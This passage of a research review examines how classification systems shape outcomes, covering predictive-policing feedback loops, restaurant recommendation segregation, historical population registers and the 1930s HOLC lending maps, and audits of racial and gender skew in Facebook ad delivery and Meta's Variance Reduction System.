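With rates this close, the urn approaches its end state very slowly. Ignoring chance, the number of black balls grows as the 1.1th power of the number of red ones. Starting from 100 of each, B would hold 90% of the balls only after about 3.5 trillion recorded crimes, more than any police force will ever record.

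The drift is much faster when areas differ more in crime and old records gradually drop out of the urn. Ensign and colleagues simulated 1,000 days using figures from Oakland, California. They compared the area with the most recorded drug crime first with the second-highest area, then with a randomly chosen one. Patrols allocated by the true crime rates would have gone to the top area 56.7% of the time in the first comparison and 61% in the second. In both, the simulated patrols converged on going there every time.

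Residents also report crimes, whether or not an officer is nearby. Suppose these reports reflect the true crime rates, and the police give them a weight v between 0 and 1, leaving 1 − v for crimes that patrols find. If a and b now stand for the crime rates in A and B, the long-run share x of patrols that go to A solves:

(1 − v)(b − a)x² − [(1 − v)(b − a) + v(a + b)]x + va = 0

For crime rates of 10% and 11%, the results are:

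| Weight on residents' reports | Long-run share of patrols in area B |
|---|---|
| 0% | 100% |
| 10% | 62.4% |
| 50% | 53.6% |
| 100% | 52.4% (the correct share) |

Even a small weight on reports stops the runaway, and an equal weight removes nearly all of the error. The error is larger where crime rates differ more. With the Oakland figures and equal weights, the formula sends about 60% of patrols to the top area instead of 56.7% in one case, and 66% instead of 61% in another.

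Real reports don't simply reflect crime, however. *Human in the Loop* (Isaac, 2018) cites a study of 26 large US cities in which 10% more officers per resident went with a 1.54% higher rate of reporting household thefts. That would add a weak feedback loop to the reports themselves. Isaac also cites British evidence that unemployed and low-income people report fewer of the crimes they suffer. Software trained on reports could therefore send too few patrols to their neighbourhoods.

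Ensign and colleagues propose correcting the loop by discarding some records of crimes that patrols find. If 90% of patrols go to A, the police delete 90% of these records from A and 10% from B. This cancels out the extra data that A gets from having nine times as many patrols. The police keep all residents' reports, because these do not depend on patrols in the model. In simulations with a real forecasting program, the corrected forecasts were noisy but fluctuated around the true crime ratio. The method requires police to record whether a patrol found each crime or a resident reported it, and it may fail if either kind of record misrepresents the true crime rates.

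### Real software in simulated cities

The program in those simulations was PredPol, named after the US company that sold it. It divides a city into small squares and forecasts the crime rate in square s at time t:

rate = μ_s + Σ θω e^(−ω(t − t_i))

Here μ_s is the square's usual crime rate, and the sum runs over past crimes there, at times t_i. Each crime temporarily raises the forecast, as an earthquake raises the risk of aftershocks. θ sets the size of this effect, and ω sets how fast it fades. If ω is 0.1 per day, the effect halves in about a week. The formula does not include race, and the company said this removed the risk of civil rights violations.

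Lum and Isaac (2016), in *To predict and serve?*, applied the published formula to Oakland police records of drug crimes. To measure drug crime without relying on police data, they built a synthetic population (an artificial list of residents that matches the census) and used a 2011 national health survey to estimate how many drug users lived in each 150-metre square. The estimated users were spread across the city roughly in line with population. The arrests clustered around two mostly non-white, low-income areas, which had about 200 times as many arrests as the areas outside them.

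Lum and Isaac then recorded which squares the formula would have picked on each day of 2011. Black residents would have experienced targeted policing at about twice the rate of white residents, and people of other races at 1.5 times the white rate, although estimated drug use was similar across the groups. This first run had no feedback. In a second run, they added 20% to the recorded crime wherever the formula sent patrols, and the formula assigned a steadily higher probability to crime being concentrated in those places.

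Critics objected that people do not always use drugs at home and that PredPol did not forecast drug crime. *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias*, from the Human Rights Data Analysis Group (HRDAG), the non-profit where Lum and Isaac worked, gives their answers. They answer the first objection by noting that about 65% of the recorded incidents involved possession and that research suggests most drug use happens indoors. They answer the second by explaining that they chose drug crime because the health survey offered an independent comparison, and they argue that the same problem would affect any forecast from unrepresentative records. The first answer is only partly convincing, since a survey of drug use does not measure street dealing, which may explain some of the clustering. The feedback result does not depend on the survey, but the extra 20% was an assumption.

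The Markup (2021), a news organisation that investigates technology, points out that Lum and Isaac did not use any predictions that PredPol had given to police. They also did not calculate how unequal the patrols would have been without the software. They acknowledge that human analysts often used the same data, in many cases with discriminatory results.

Semsar, Waters and colleagues (2026), in *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing*, used simulations of Baltimore to compare PredPol with ordinary hot-spot policing, which sends officers to places with many past crimes. One hot-spot version used the last month of records and another used a longer history. Each simulation covered 300 days from 1 January 2019, and real crimes recorded before that date determined the first day's patrols. The researchers ran 20 simulations in each of eight settings,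 which had 40 or 400 officers, included or excluded residents' reports, and covered all crimes or only aggravated assaults. Each officer in a neighbourhood had a 50% chance of detecting a crime there, so two officers detected 75% of crimes. The detected crimes, together with any reported ones, then guided the next day's patrols.

All three methods produced feedback and racial bias. PredPol detected the largest share of crimes in seven of the eight settings. The researchers compared each neighbourhood's share of police with its share of crime, and on this measure PredPol had the smallest average gap between Black and white neighbourhoods in six settings. But its patrols became less evenly spread across neighbourhoods in all eight settings, compared with six for the one-month hot-spot method and three for the longer one. PredPol might therefore lose its advantage if the simulation ran beyond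 300 days, though changes in the crimes themselves also affected the trends.

The direction of the bias depended on the crime data. PredPol's patrols shifted towards Black neighbourhoods when it used assault records, and towards white neighbourhoods in most settings when it used records of all crimes. With all crimes, eight of the ten areas that PredPol most often over-policed (gave a larger share of police than their share of crime) were white. Black neighbourhoods still received more police on average in most of the simulations.

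These results assume that Baltimore's crime records are accurate. If past policing put too many crimes from Black neighbourhoods into the records, the study would count some excess patrols there as justified. It also assumed that residents everywhere report 40% of crimes. Semsar and colleagues describe a simulation of Bogotá, by Nil-Jana Akpinar and others, in which reporting rates varied between districts. Forecasts trained only on victims' reports missed hot spots in districts where people reported less, whatever the true crime rate. The Baltimore model also leaves out any deterrent effect of patrols, which could weaken the feedback loop by leaving less crime to find. Field trials can test the software with real officers, but their published results cover arrests and not the long-run distribution of patrols.

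### Restaurant recommendations and segregation

Feedback can also affect whom people meet. An app that suggests restaurants learns from where its users eat, and its suggestions influence where they eat next. *Recommendation Feedback Loops Shape Urban Income Segregation and Venue Visitation* (Weng, Mauro and colleagues, 2026) simulates this feedback in Boston, San Francisco, Detroit and Chicago. It uses phone location records from October 2016 to March 2017 for 20,000 residents, selected in equal numbers from four income groups. The records contain no incomes, so the study assigns each resident the income group of their home neighbourhood.

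The simulated residents kept their real daily schedules, and the app changed only where they ate. For each food trip, it suggested 20 places within a realistic distance that still had room. The resident then chose one, and was more likely to pick places that the algorithm scored higher. The researchers retrained the algorithm every week for about three years, each time on the previous four months of visits. They measured experienced segregation with the index S from the first section, which runs from 0 (fully mixed) to 1 (fully segregated).

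They compared four algorithms. The first recommends the places that a person already visits most. The second recommends places that share customers with those places, and the third recommends places popular with people who have similar habits. The fourth looks at where everyone tends to go next from the kind of place and area the person is leaving. The average values of S were:

| Area | Actual visits | Own habits | Similar places | Similar people | Everyone's next stop |
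|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boston | 0.291 | 0.353 | 0.283 | 0.225 | 0.182 |
| San Francisco | 0.319 | 0.382 | 0.318 | 0.279 | 0.236 |
| Detroit | 0.276 | 0.323 | 0.277 | 0.226 | 0.189 |
| Chicago | 0.299 | 0.343 | 0.295 | 0.252 | 0.214 |

The own-habits algorithm predicted people's past choices most accurately, and it left them 15% to 21% more segregated than they were in their actual visits. In every area, the more accurate algorithms produced more segregation. People often return to familiar places, so an algorithm that recommends those places predicts their choices well but also keeps them among the same people. Retraining caused about three quarters of the increase in segregation. In Boston, segregation of the poorest group, already the most segregated, rose from 0.360 to 0.413.

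The same location records could also reduce segregation. The similar-people algorithm lowered it by 13% to 23%, and the next-stop algorithm by 26% to 37%, though it predicted people's choices badly. A random choice among reachable places in Boston gave a segregation score of 0.163, well below the real-life score of 0.291, so distance alone does not explain why richer and poorer people eat apart. However, the similar-people algorithm left 62% to 71% of restaurants and other food venues without any simulated visitors, more than any other algorithm. This was more common in quieter and poorer neighbourhoods.

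The figure of 15% to 21% assumes that residents follow the app on every food trip. When they followed it on only 25% to 75% of trips in Boston, the algorithms still ranked in the same order of segregation. The most segregating algorithm is an extreme case because it suggests only places the person already knows, and many people open a restaurant app to find somewhere new. Weng and colleagues did not test any actual company's algorithms.

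They also tested a remedy in Boston. It re-ranks an existing algorithm's suggestions by giving extra points to places with few recent visitors:

new score = (1 − w) × old score + w × bonus for few visitors

The researchers raised w as far as they could without losing more than 15% of the algorithm's accuracy. Segregation fell by 14% under the similar-places algorithm, 7% under own habits and 4% under similar people, but rose by 1% under the next-stop algorithm. Under own habits, segregation was still 13% higher than in actual visits. The number of places without visitors fell by more than half under all four algorithms. These figures come from a single run per algorithm, so the smallest changes in segregation may be due to chance. Switching from own habits to similar places, without any re-ranking, lowered segregation by 14% to 20% across the four areas and reduced accuracy by only 4% to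 5%.

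## Historical records of population registers and lending maps

Archives cover fewer cases than simulations can, but historians know how those cases ended. Long before computers were common, governments classified whole populations on paper cards and coloured maps.

The technique for identifying people could be very simple. Seltzer and Anderson (2001), in *The Dark Side of Numbers*, quote a memoir of the San Carlos reservation in Arizona, where the authorities took a census in 1884 and gave each Native American man a brass tag. The tag's shape showed his tribe, a letter showed his band, and a number matched his entry in a book of names. To find some deer poachers, an officer lined up a band, read the tags and picked out the men he wanted.

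The statistician William Seltzer and the historian Margo Anderson list ten cases in which officials used population data in genocide, internment or forced removal, or tried to build systems that others would probably have used that way. Six of the cases concern the Holocaust. Seltzer and Anderson distinguish names and addresses, which police can use to find a particular person, from counts for a village or city block, which police can use to decide where to search. They started from known abuses and then looked for the data behind them, so their list shows how officials used the data but not how often registers lead to abuse.

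### The Dutch population register

When Germany invaded in May 1940, the Netherlands had just completed a modern population register. Each municipality kept a card for every resident, recording their address and religion. In 1938 H. W. Methorst, the head of the statistics office, had praised the new system for following each person "from cradle to grave", and he expected it to simplify administration and help social research.

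In January 1941 the occupiers ordered everyone with a Jewish grandparent to register with their municipality, and about 160,000 people did. J. L. Lentz, who by then ran the national registration office, adapted the general system to create special registers of Jews and of Roma and Sinti. The police could look up where a Jewish family lived, and a "J" stamped on identity cards identified Jews at street checks. Lentz's office also kept central copies of the cards, so the police could check for forgeries. Seltzer and Anderson think officials such as Lentz acted more from professional zeal and career opportunism than from ideology.

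Seltzer and Anderson report that 73% of Dutch Jews died, compared with 40% of Jews in Belgium and 25% in France. In September 1941, a senior German official in the Netherlands was already stressing how much the registers helped. Seltzer and Anderson also note that Jewish refugees from Germany and elsewhere died at a lower rate than Dutch Jews, and think the best explanation is that many refugees had avoided registration.

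But the occupiers made Jews register in Belgium and France too. The Paris police built a card index from a compulsory registration in October 1940 and used it for the mass arrests of July 1942, yet three quarters of the Jews in France survived. The Netherlands differed in other ways. Nazi civilians and the SS had more power there than in Belgium or France, Dutch officials and police mostly complied, and the country had few hiding places and no border with a neutral state. The Dutch researcher Marnix Croes found in 2006 that survival also varied widely between Dutch municipalities, although they all used the same registration system. The refugees had another advantage. Some had lived in the Westerbork camp since before the occupation and held posts in its administration, which delayed their deportation.

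In Denmark the German police seized the Jewish community's records before their raid of October 1943. By the time they reached the addresses, most families had heard a warning and hidden, and more than 7,000 escaped to Sweden. A list of names helps the police only if the people on it are still at home and neighbours and officials do not hide them. The Dutch register clearly helped the occupiers find people, but nobody can work out from national death rates how many of the dead would have lived without it.

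Hundreds of separate town halls held the Dutch cards, but this made little difference because almost none of them refused to hand over their records. In March 1943 a resistance group set fire to the Amsterdam register and destroyed part of it, and in April 1944 British aircraft bombed the building in The Hague that held the central copies. By then the Germans had deported most of the Jews they would deport from the Netherlands.

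### The US census and the removal of Japanese Americans

In 1942 the US Army removed more than 110,000 people of Japanese ancestry, most of them American citizens, from the West Coast and confined them in camps. The Census Bureau had recorded race in the 1940 census, and it published its first special figures on Japanese Americans two days after Japan attacked Pearl Harbor. In January 1942 it gave the Army counts for each census tract, an area of a few thousand people. It later supplied maps showing the number of Japanese Americans on each city block, and in February it sent Calvert Dedrick, one of its most senior technical staff, to San Francisco to help. The Army needed figures for small places because it divided the coast into 108 areas of about a thousand Japanese Americans each and cleared them one at a time.

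None of this required the Bureau to reveal anyone's name. In 2001 Seltzer and Anderson wrote that no definitive evidence had emerged that the Bureau had released individual records. In 2007 they reported documents showing that in 1943 the Bureau gave the Treasury the names of Japanese Americans in the Washington area. This disclosure came after the removal from the West Coast and played no part in it.

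The census secrecy law gave little protection. The Bureau's director offered to ignore it so that defence authorities could check information on individuals, and Congress then set it aside in the Second War Powers Act of 1942. Handing over the block counts broke no promise about individual records, but Seltzer and Anderson report general agreement that it violated the spirit of the law.

The Army could probably have carried out the removal without the census block counts, though more slowly, because it posted notices ordering everyone of Japanese ancestry to report and nearly everyone obeyed. Hawaii had more Japanese American residents than the whole West Coast, and the same census had counted them by race, but the authorities interned fewer than 2,000 of them. The two outcomes differed because of a political decision: Hawaii's economy depended on Japanese American workers, and the local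 commander opposed a mass removal.

Seltzer and Anderson think the surest safeguard is not to record the trait at all, but they acknowledge that some minority groups want such figures as evidence of discrimination. Publishing results from a sample is a weaker protection. A sample cannot supply a full list of names, but a large one may still show which districts to search.

### Apartheid's racial register

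For decades, South Africa's government used a national register to decide where people could live. The Population Registration Act of 1950 required officials to record every resident as white, "coloured" or "native", the term then used for Black Africans. Officials made the first classifications largely from the 1951 census forms. The law originally classified people by their appearance and how others generally regarded them, and a board heard disputes. From 1967 a person's classification usually followed that of their parents, so a clerk's entry from the 1950s could determine the official race of children born later.

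The Group Areas Act, also passed in 1950, let the government reserve a district for one racial group. Members of other groups lost the right to live there and often had to sell their homes. In 1966 the government declared District Six in Cape Town a white area, and later removed about 60,000 people, most of them classed as coloured. The Act had its own definitions of the groups, but they followed similar tests. The race printed on an identity document therefore gave inspectors quick evidence that someone was living in an area reserved for another group. By the early 1980s officials had moved more than 800,000 people under the Act.

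F. W. de Klerk, the last president under apartheid, called the Population Registration Act the system's "cornerstone", but the central records were disorderly. *Biometric State* (2014), by the historian Keith Breckenridge, examines the bureau in Pretoria that was supposed to hold the fingerprints and work history of every adult African. The bureau's staff could not keep up with classifying the prints and updating the files, so it often failed at its main task of confirming people's identities.

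This disorder is evidence against the idea of an all-knowing state, but it gave people little protection. A policeman did not need to consult Pretoria to stop an African man in a white district and arrest him because his pass book lacked the right stamp. Between 1916 and 1984 the authorities arrested or prosecuted people under the pass laws more than 17 million times, in many cases before the bureau existed. Errors in a register can also cause harm, because the person with the wrong entry has to prove the mistake.

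South African cities were segregated before 1950. A 1923 law let towns confine most African residents to separate townships without a national register. Parliament repealed both 1950 Acts in 1991, but most neighbourhoods stayed strongly segregated because prices, incomes and the layout of the cities had not changed. The register mattered most where neighbourhoods were mixed and a person's group could be disputed, as in District Six, because the government had to classify residents before it could say who had to leave.

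### The 1930s lending maps

The best-known American case is that of the Home Owners' Loan Corporation (HOLC), a federal agency that mapped neighbourhoods by lending risk but did not order anyone to move. It took over about a million troubled mortgages between 1933 and 1936 and gave the borrowers easier terms. From 1935 to 1940 its staff, advised by local estate agents and lenders, graded neighbourhoods in 239 cities as A (green), B (blue), C (yellow) or D (red). They treated Black, Jewish and some immigrant residents as a bad influence on an area. In Tacoma, Washington, they wrote that one red district might have earned a "low yellow" but for its Black and foreign residents. Many people trace the word "redlining" to the red on these maps. It means refusing loans to a neighbourhood because of who lives there.

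Aaronson, Hartley and Mazumder, in *The Effects of the 1930s HOLC “Redlining” Maps*, combined the maps of 149 cities with census records from 1910 to 2010. They compared strips a quarter of a mile wide on either side of a border, since people living that close together have similar access to jobs, shops and transport. But the two sides were already diverging before HOLC drew the maps. Along borders between D and C areas, the Black share of residents was about 3 percentage points higher on the D side in 1910 and about 7 points higher in 1930. A simple comparison of the two sides would wrongly attribute this existing gap to the maps.

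The researchers therefore looked for similar lines that HOLC had not drawn. They laid a half-mile grid over each city and kept the grid lines that did not follow a HOLC border. From the 1910 to 1930 censuses they estimated the probability p that a line with such differences between its two sides would be a HOLC border, and gave each comparison line the weight p/(1 − p). A line with p = 0.8 thus counts 16 times as much as one with p = 0.2. If "gap" means the lower-graded side minus the higher-graded side, the estimated effect in year t is:

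effect = (gap_t − gap_1930 at real borders) − (gap_t − gap_1930 at comparison lines)

This effect on the Black share along D–C borders peaked at 11.1 percentage points in 1970 and was 2 or 3 points from 1990 onward. Almost half of the 1970 figure comes from the comparison lines, where a 5.3-point gap in 1930 had closed by 1960. Some of that closing may be due to chance, because a grid line gets a high weight if it happens to run along a gap in the early censuses, and accidental gaps tend to shrink.

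A second method avoids this problem by using only the real borders that seemed least likely given the census data. HOLC staff may have drawn some of these along a convenient street just to close off an area. Along the D–C borders in this group, there was almost no racial gap from 1910 to 1930. The gap then grew to 9.1 points in 1970 and shrank to 1.6 points by 2010.

Housing gaps changed in a similar way. Along all D–C borders, home ownership was 3 to 4 percentage points lower on the D side until 1980, and 1 to 2 points lower from 1990. House values were about 16% lower on the D side in 1930, 27% in 1980 and 3% in 2010. Both gaps soon closed along the comparison lines.

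The borders between C and B areas are a cleaner test of the effect on racial composition, because hardly any Black people lived on either side in 1930. By 1970 the Black share was more than 8 percentage points higher on the C side, and in 2010 it was still about 2 points higher. Home ownership was 7 points lower on the C side in 2010, or 3.5 points lower along the borders least likely to have been drawn, and house values were 7.5% lower.

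Aaronson and colleagues estimate that the maps explain less than half of the gaps between whole D and C neighbourhoods. They attribute to the maps 15% to 30% of the gaps in Black population share and home ownership from 1950 to 1980, and 40% of the gap in house values.

They also compared cities just above and just below HOLC's population cutoff, since it mapped only cities with at least 40,000 people. In 27 mapped cities just above the cutoff, home ownership rose from 48% in 1930 to 55% in 1980. In 26 unmapped cities just below it, the rate rose from 46% to 58%, so the increase was 5 points smaller in the mapped cities. This comparison does not depend on where anyone drew a border, but it covers only 53 small cities.

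### Whether the maps or other federal practices did the damage

The economist Price Fishback and his co-authors reply that the maps mostly recorded what was already there. *The HOLC Maps* (Fishback, LaVoice and colleagues, 2023) covers nine of the ten largest US cities. More than 95% of Black home owners in those cities lived in D areas, but 92% of the home owners in D areas were white. Within D areas, Black districts were worse off than white ones, whereas they should have been better off if HOLC's staff had marked them down only because of race. In 1930, before the maps were drawn, house prices dropped 9% at the crossing from C to D areas. The study concludes that bias in drawing the maps explains at most 4% to 20% of the concentration of Black households in D areas.

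That estimate covers only the mapmakers' own bias. It takes the poverty and crowding of Black neighbourhoods as given, although discrimination in jobs and housing had helped cause both, as Fishback and colleagues stress. Even an accurate map could do harm if lenders used it to refuse creditworthy borrowers in low-rated areas.

HOLC itself did not use the maps to refuse those loans, because it had made about 90% of them before the mapping began. The Federal Housing Administration (FHA), founded in 1934, insured private lenders against losses on mortgages, and its exclusions had a direct effect on credit. It later destroyed its records of where it had insured loans. Fishback, Rose and colleagues (2021), in *New Evidence on Redlining by Federal Housing Programs in the 1930s*, reconstructed them from county land records in Baltimore, Peoria and Greensboro. The percentages for Baltimore, by the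 grade that HOLC later gave each area, were:

| | A | B | C | D | Ungraded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Home owners, 1940 | 4.0 | 22.7 | 33.8 | 23.4 | 16.2 |
| HOLC loans | 2.3 | 29.9 | 39.9 | 23.2 | 4.7 |
| FHA-insured loans | 12.8 | 54.5 | 23.9 | 1.6 | 7.4 |

Areas graded D received a share of HOLC loans nearly equal to their share of home owners, but almost no FHA insurance. The researchers found only one FHA-insured loan to a Black borrower in Greensboro, which had about 1,300 Black home owners in 1940, and 25 in Baltimore. Eleven of the Baltimore borrowers lived in Morgan Park, a well-off district built for Black residents, where deeds kept white people out. The FHA's manuals treated racial mixing as a risk to property values, so homes in a separate Black suburb could qualify for insurance even though homes on a mixed street could not.

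In 1935 and 1936 the FHA was already avoiding the areas that HOLC would grade D when it finished its maps of these three cities in 1937 and 1938. The pattern hardly changed afterwards, which is strong evidence that the FHA did not need HOLC's maps there. But the FHA had its own, more detailed centralised data system. By the end of 1935 relief agencies had surveyed housing block by block in 152 cities, and the FHA used the survey of Peoria to study lending risk on all 1,167 of its blocks. It also told lenders which neighbourhoods it would insure. So even if the blame shifts from HOLC to the FHA, a federal classification of neighbourhoods is still central to the explanation, and the FHA's was tied to mortgage insurance.

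HOLC's maps could have had an effect of their own only if somebody outside HOLC used them. The FHA received copies sometime between 1937 and 1940. Researchers dispute whether private lenders saw them, and both sides cite the same letter, in which a Chicago estate agent hoped to "borrow" a map when a HOLC official was not looking. Aaronson and colleagues take it as a sign that maps leaked, while Fishback and colleagues report it as a sign that HOLC kept them secret. Reaves, Newton and colleagues (2026) argue in *How the Federal Home Loan Bank Board Shared Home Owners' Loan Corporation Maps With Private Industry* that HOLC's parent agency knew lenders would use the maps to direct credit.

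Lenders could also copy HOLC's method without seeing its maps. According to The Metropole's *Pair HOLC Maps with FHA Maps to Tell a More Complete Story* (2023), HOLC's parent agency held mapping workshops with several hundred institutions and handed out instructions. If banks then drew their own lines along slightly different streets, a study of HOLC's borders would miss part of the effect.

Another weakness of the border studies is that estate agents may have known which streets were about to decline, for reasons no census recorded, and drawn the borders there. Cragun and Barnett (2025), in *The Impact of 1930s Maps of Mortgage Risk on Modern Home Ownership*, compared neighbouring blocks in Birmingham, Alabama. Home ownership was lower on the lower-graded side in 2010, but it had been lower in 1940 too, so a comparison for 2010 alone would greatly exaggerate the maps' effect. This is a serious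 objection to simple border comparisons, but less so to the work of Aaronson and colleagues, who measured the earlier gaps and adjusted for them. Cragun and Barnett also assume that the maps had had little effect by 1940.

Hynsjö and Perdoni (2024) dispute that assumption in *Mapping Out Institutional Discrimination*. They see the maps as a forerunner of today's mortgage algorithms. They trained a program to grade neighbourhoods as HOLC had, and it matched HOLC's grades for more than 90% of the neighbourhoods held back for testing. They then compared D areas in mapped cities with areas in unmapped cities that the program graded D. By 1940, property values in the mapped D areas had fallen substantially and the Black share of the population had risen moderately. White residents had become more likely to move, but Black residents had not. The effect on property values lasted until the early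 1980s, and they found no effects in present-day cities. *Sorting or Siting?* uses a similar comparison and also finds that the maps increased segregation.

These comparisons are the best evidence that the maps themselves had an effect, because Hynsjö and Perdoni know of no FHA rule that changed at 40,000 residents. The maps probably made segregation somewhat worse and lowered house values for some decades, but the popular claim that they created American housing segregation is wrong. Segregation had been rising for decades before HOLC existed, and the FHA kept credit out of the same areas without HOLC's help.

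The German occupiers of the Netherlands and the South African government already intended to remove or separate people, and population registers made this easier to enforce, even where the central files were in disorder. The lending maps are evidence on a different question, whether classification alone can cause segregation, which is harder to establish. A HOLC grade had no legal force over where people lived, unlike a Group Areas proclamation or Denmark's present-day lists of disadvantaged neighbourhoods. It could separate people only if lenders, insurers and buyers acted on it, and many of them were already avoiding the same streets.

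## Audit experiments on advertising, pricing and housing advice

Historians still disagree about whether lenders used the 1930s maps, partly because they can't run experiments on those lenders. Researchers can use paired audits to test systems that are still running. They send a system two requests or advertisements that differ in one respect and compare the results. Fair-housing groups have long used this method to test people, such as estate agents. Two testers with similar incomes and needs, one Black and one white, visit the same agent and later compare the homes they were shown.

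The comparison matters because the result for a single advertisement is hard to interpret. If 60% of the people who see an advertisement are Black, the platform may have favoured Black users, but it may also be that more of them were online that day or that other advertisers bid more to reach white users. A second advertisement with the same budget, timing and target audience runs under the same conditions. If only 45% of its viewers are Black, the difference must come from the content of the advertisements and how the platform and its users respond to it.

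### Who sees a job or housing advertisement

Advertisers on Facebook choose a target audience, but the platform decides which members of that audience see the advertisement. It holds an auction for each advertising space. The winner depends on the advertisers' bids and on how the platform predicts each user will respond, which it estimates from records of users' past behaviour. As a result, a job advertisement targeted at everyone can be shown mostly to men.

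When HUD accused Facebook of housing discrimination in 2019, the company replied that HUD had "no evidence" that Facebook's delivery software played a part. In *Discrimination through optimization*, Ali, Sapiezynski and colleagues (2019) tested whether it did by buying hundreds of advertisements, most with a budget of $20 a day, for more than $8,500 in total. Facebook reports viewers' gender but not their race, so the researchers uploaded names from North Carolina's voter records, which list race. They chose Black voters from some parts of the state and white voters from others, so they could infer viewers' race from their location. They ran each housing advertisement again with the areas swapped, to rule out differences in local taste.

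Researchers advertised eleven kinds of job, targeting the same audience with the same budget. In the most extreme cases, advertisements for lumber jobs reached an audience that was 90% male and 72% white, those for supermarket cashier jobs reached one that was 85% female, and those for taxi jobs reached one that was 75% Black. The researchers also advertised cheap and luxury homes to rent or buy. Some of these advertisements reached an audience that was more than 72% Black, others one that was as low as 51% Black. A plain advertisement that only linked to Google reached about the same share of Black users as the former group, so the skew came from the housing advertisements that reached a smaller share.

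An advertiser's budget alone can skew who sees an advertisement. When Ali and colleagues ran the same advertisement with daily budgets from $1 to $50, the audience was more than 55% male at the lowest budgets and less than 45% male at the highest. This is probably because women click more often, which makes them more expensive to reach, so an advertiser with a small budget loses the auctions for them.

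Facebook's own predictions also skew who sees an ad. The researchers showed this with pictures that were 98% transparent, which people saw as blank white squares but software could still read. Among all US users, hidden, stereotypically masculine pictures reached an audience that was about 60% male, compared with about 45% for feminine ones. Viewers could not have reacted to pictures they could not see, so Facebook's software must have classified the pictures itself.

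The software's predictions may have been accurate on average, since more men than women may click on advertisements for lumber jobs. Even so, a woman who wants such a job is less likely to hear about it. Ali and colleagues caution that their figures describe their own advertisements and may not hold for others.

### Advertisements for colleges

Lumber and cashier jobs differ in many ways, so users may have good reasons to respond to them differently. Imana, Korolova and Heidemann (2024), in *Auditing for Racial Discrimination in the Delivery of Education Ads*, chose a closer match. They paired online degrees at for-profit colleges, where 25% of US students are Black, with online degrees at public universities, where 14% are. They ran three pairs, one of them Strayer University and Colorado State University, for 24 hours with a budget of $50 per advertisement. The texts matched, and the pictures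 showed only a campus or a logo. For each pair they calculated:

D = Black share of the for-profit college's viewers − Black share of the public university's viewers

If the platform treats the two offers alike, D should be close to 0 regardless of who is online. D was above 0 in all six tests (three pairs, each with two audiences), and the difference from 0 was statistically significant in five. D was larger when the researchers used the colleges' own advertisements, which showed a Black student for the for-profit college and a white student for the public university. For the Strayer pair, D was 0.07 in one test with neutral advertisements and 0.11 in one with the colleges' own.

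Seeing too many ads for poor-quality colleges may harm people, whereas the harm in housing comes from missing a good offer. Imana and colleagues cite research in which students at for-profit colleges earned less and defaulted on more loans than comparable students elsewhere. They also tested ads for three private universities that had faced legal scrutiny over their marketing or recruitment. For one of these, DeVry University, 52% of viewers were Black, compared with 44% for Colorado State.

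The colleges still differed in name and reputation, so the software may have picked up real differences in users' interest. The researchers argue that this does not clear Meta, Facebook's owner, because once there is an unequal outcome, the law on indirect discrimination requires the platform to justify it.

### The Meta settlement and its correction system

The US Justice Department sued Meta over housing advertisements in June 2022 and settled the case the same day. Meta denied wrongdoing but agreed to pay a $115,054 penalty, the highest the law allowed (Reuters, 2022). It also agreed not to offer housing advertisers targeting options that directly describe race or other protected traits. Such options had been controversial since 2016, when ProPublica journalists placed housing advertisements that excluded users by "ethnic affinity".

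Banning such options could not correct the skew in delivery, so the settlement also required Meta to build a Variance Reduction System (VRS). Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, describe how it works. It starts with the eligible audience, meaning everyone who fits the advertiser's target and has seen any advertisement on Meta's platforms in the past 30 days. A group's eligible ratio is its share of all the advertisement views in that audience over those 30 days. Its delivery ratio is its share of the views of this particular advertisement. The system then calculates:

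variance = ½ Σ |eligible ratio − delivery ratio|

The sum runs over two groups for gender and four for race. Suppose men and women each have an eligible ratio of 50%, but men get 40% of the views and women 60%. The variance is ½ × (0.1 + 0.1) = 0.1, so one view in ten would have to go to a man instead of a woman to match the eligible ratios. The formula has the same form as the dissimilarity index for neighbourhoods.

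The system corrects the gap by changing the advertiser's bids. In Meta's auction, the advertisement with the highest total value wins:

total value = bid × estimated action rate + quality score

The estimated action rate is the predicted chance that the user will click or do whatever else the advertiser wants. In an invented example, a housing advertisement has a bid of 5, an action rate of 2% for one man and a quality score of 0.03. Its total value is 5 × 0.02 + 0.03 = 0.13, so it loses to a rival with 0.15. If the system multiplies the bid by 1.5, the total value rises to 0.18 and the man sees the housing advertisement.

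Users tell Meta their gender but not their race, so Meta estimates race from surnames and postcodes. The software that adjusts the bids receives the latest variance and a numerical summary of the person who would see the advertisement, but not that person's gender or estimated race. The correction still depends on estimating users' race, a kind of inference that worries critics of data systems.

The settlement sets the minimum share of housing advertisements that must stay within each limit:

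| Views per advertisement | Gender variance up to 5% | Gender variance up to 10% | Race variance up to 5% | Race variance up to 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least 300 | 78.3% | 90.2% | 56.8% | 80.1% |
| At least 1,000 | 84.5% | 91.7% | 61.0% | 81.0% |

Meta launched the system for US housing advertisements in January 2023. TipRanks' *Meta Platforms issues update on ads fairness efforts* quotes Roy Austin, a Meta vice president, as saying the VRS would advance the "equitable distribution" of advertisements. He also promised to extend it to job and credit advertisements, which the settlement did not require. A consulting firm, Guidehouse, checks Meta's compliance but relies on figures that Meta supplies. According to the Justice Department, court oversight was to run until 27 June 2026. By early December, there was no news of an extension.

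Imana and colleagues point out that Meta could meet these targets without giving more people a fair chance. The formula counts views, so an advertisement that 100 men see once and one woman sees 100 times counts as perfectly balanced by gender. The targets also count every advertisement equally. In a sample of nearly 33,000 political advertisements, the largest 19% received about 79% of all views. If housing advertisements follow the same pattern, Meta could leave most views uncorrected and still meet the 81% target for race, though the researchers do not show that it does.

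Researchers also tested Meta's Variance Reduction System (VRS) from outside by running each advertisement twice, once declared as housing, which switches the VRS on, and once undeclared. Meta can reject undeclared housing advertisements, so they used advertisements for a hair product, golf, two universities, insurance and financial services. They ran 36 pairs, giving each advertisement a budget of $20 for 24 hours. Racial variance was above 10% in all 18 race tests without the VRS and below 10% in all 18 with it. Gender variance was already below 5% without the VRS in 15 of 18 tests.

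Meta does not publish its eligible ratios, so the researchers estimated them from the average delivery of the advertisements the VRS had corrected. This may make the system look more accurate than it is. The raw shares do not depend on this estimate and also show a large effect. Black users made up 60% to 65% of the hair product's audience without the VRS and 43% to 44% with it.

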